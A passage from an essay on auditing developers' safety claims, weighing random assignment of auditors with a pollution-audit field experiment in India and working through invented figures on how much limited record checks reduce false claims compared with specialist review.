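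Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully and the factories cut their pollution, which suggests that random assignment may be worthwhile despite the lost competition. But pollution auditors already knew how to take a reading. When nobody yet knows how to design a test, random assignment can make a virologist's report more honest without improving the test.

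### Whether a limited review is better than none

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 safety claims by developers are false, and record checks catch 30 of those without rejecting any true claims. Of the 970 claims that pass, 70 are false, so the chance that a given claim is false falls from 10% to about 7%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that a clean record check may justify only a small increase in confidence, though a reader who makes that adjustment is still better off than without the check.

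The record check does harm when it replaces something better. Imagine an official who used to send half of all claims to specialists, who caught 80% of the false ones they saw, or 40 of the 100. If the official stops doing this because the record checks come back clean, the official catches only 30 false claims instead of 40. If the official keeps the specialists and adds the record checks, the total rises above 40, unless the checks catch only claims that the specialists would have caught anyway.

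A limited review is worth having when the alternative is the developer's word alone, which is the usual situation today. It may also deter some misconduct. But a law or contract should not accept it as a substitute for specialist review. The auditor can help by calling the work a record check instead of a safety audit, and by putting "we did not assess whether the marks were correct" in the same paragraph as the score, so that it is harder for a developer to quote the score without the caveat.
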